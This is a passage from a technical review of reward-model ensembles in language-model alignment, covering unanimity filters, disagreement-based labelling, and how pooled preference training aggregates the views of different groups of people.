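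In tests on general instructions, a faster version that takes the minimum word by word beat the original Llama model's answers 76.1 percent of the time. Two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization scored 70.7 and 69.7 percent. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4 percent. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while the new method levelled off. Two or three ensemble members were enough, and adding more eventually hurt the two smaller models tested because each member had less data to learn from. Training the members on separate data should make their errors less alike, but they all start from the same pretrained model, which Eisenstein's results suggest is a serious limitation.

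### Unanimity as a filter for training data

Several recent projects use unanimity or near-unanimity to decide which comparisons to learn from. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) trains a reward model for grammar correction and keeps a pair of corrections only if three language models all prefer the same one. These unanimous verdicts matched human judgements better than any single model's verdicts or the majority's. Human judges reached a consensus on 31 of 50 pairs that the filter kept and 19 of 50 that it discarded. So unanimity picks out clearer cases, although people did not reach a consensus on 38 percent of the pairs the filter kept.

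*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses two reward models together to check existing labels, keeping some and reversing others. People agreed with 86 percent of the labels it kept and 92 percent of its reversals. When a single older reward model checked the labels, the figures were 69 and 57 percent. *MIRA* (2026), which trains a video generator, scores each video on three dimensions. It accepts a video as a good example only if the video does well on at least two dimensions and badly on none.

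A filter can be strict because it can discard a disputed pair and use another. An assistant has to answer the question a user asks, so these results provide little evidence about how often a veto would leave it with nothing better than its default.

Agreement is also more informative when the models come from different sources. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trained a language model on its own solutions to mathematics problems, keeping only those whose answers matched the consensus of several other models. This raised the model's score on the main test by 4.5 points. Keeping solutions that matched the correct answers raised it by 5.5 points, while keeping those that matched the model's own most common answer raised it by only 1.5, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts.

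### Disagreement as a reason to ask

When reward models disagree, a system could ask a person. Human labels are expensive, and disagreement might show where they would help most. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tested this idea on reward models for language and found that choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. Afrin and Shihab report that the ensemble's estimate of its own uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues mention that this may be because the members all shared one pretrained model. Afrin and Shihab's own experiment, with three training runs, was too small to show whether choosing by disagreement helped.

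Disagreement may be more useful when the functions stand for different values. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) presents a method for choosing which pairs of answers to label when a language model has several objectives. A pair is *conflicting* if two objectives favour opposite answers. When the researchers excluded conflicting pairs and used the same labelling budget on others, the average reward fell in all nine of their settings. When conflicting pairs were allowed, they made up 29 to 80 percent of the pairs the method chose, depending on the dataset and model. The method looks for pairs that would change the model most and are unlike those already labelled, so these results don't show that conflict alone is a good signal.

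The earlier *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found that conflicting labels can interfere with DPO when there are several objectives. The two findings are compatible, because a conflicting pair can show how objectives trade off and still be hard to learn from if the training method pushes one model towards both answers.

A system that asks for help only when its reward models disagree will never ask about an error they all share. Designers could look for these errors by having people check a random sample of the answers that every model favours. If 1 percent of those answers are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, though the person checking would still have to recognize it. A cheaper option is to send doubtful cases to a stronger language model, but that model may share the errors too. Xu and colleagues took this approach in 2026 work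 that Hahami and colleagues mention.

### Reward models for different people

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train a single reward model on them. Halpern and colleagues show that in an ideal case, with unlimited data and a separate adjustable score for each answer, this method ranks answers by a version of the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the answers it might be compared with.

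Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others with 60 percent support. Y gets 40 percent against X and 100 percent against Z, an average of 70 percent, so a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons ranks Y first. If Z had never appeared in the comparisons, X would have come first. Separate reward models for the two groups would both rank Y above Z but disagree about X, and they would still disagree about X and Y if Z were left out. Unanimity over the two models would rank Y above Z and leave the other pairs unranked.

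Pooling can even override unanimous judgements when the reward model is too simple to fit all the data. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle, such as being helpful or avoiding toxic language, as a voter that compares answers. They build on a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about *linear* reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Even the linear model that best fits the comparisons may give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy show that training can avoid this under certain idealized conditions on which pairs of answers the data compares. Keeping a separate model for each principle avoids the problem more directly, because the unanimity rule rejects any answer that every model scores lower.

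Averaging the separate models would again require an exchange rate between them. Suppose one group picks answer X over Y 95 percent of the time, and another picks Y over X 70 percent of the time. The formula for people's choices gives X a lead of 2.94 points in the first group's model and Y a lead of 0.85 in the second's, so the average favours X. But these points measure only how consistently each group chooses, so the average could favour X even if the choice matters far more to the second group.

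Unanimity would leave X and Y unranked, but it isn't clear how often people's values leave answers unranked. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asked three people which of several answers to each of 107 prompts were acceptable. Of these prompts, 85 had at least two answers that a majority found acceptable. Ordinary training optimizes for one best answer and discards this information. The result shows that many prompts have several acceptable answers, but people may still be able to rank them, since someone can find two answers acceptable and prefer one.
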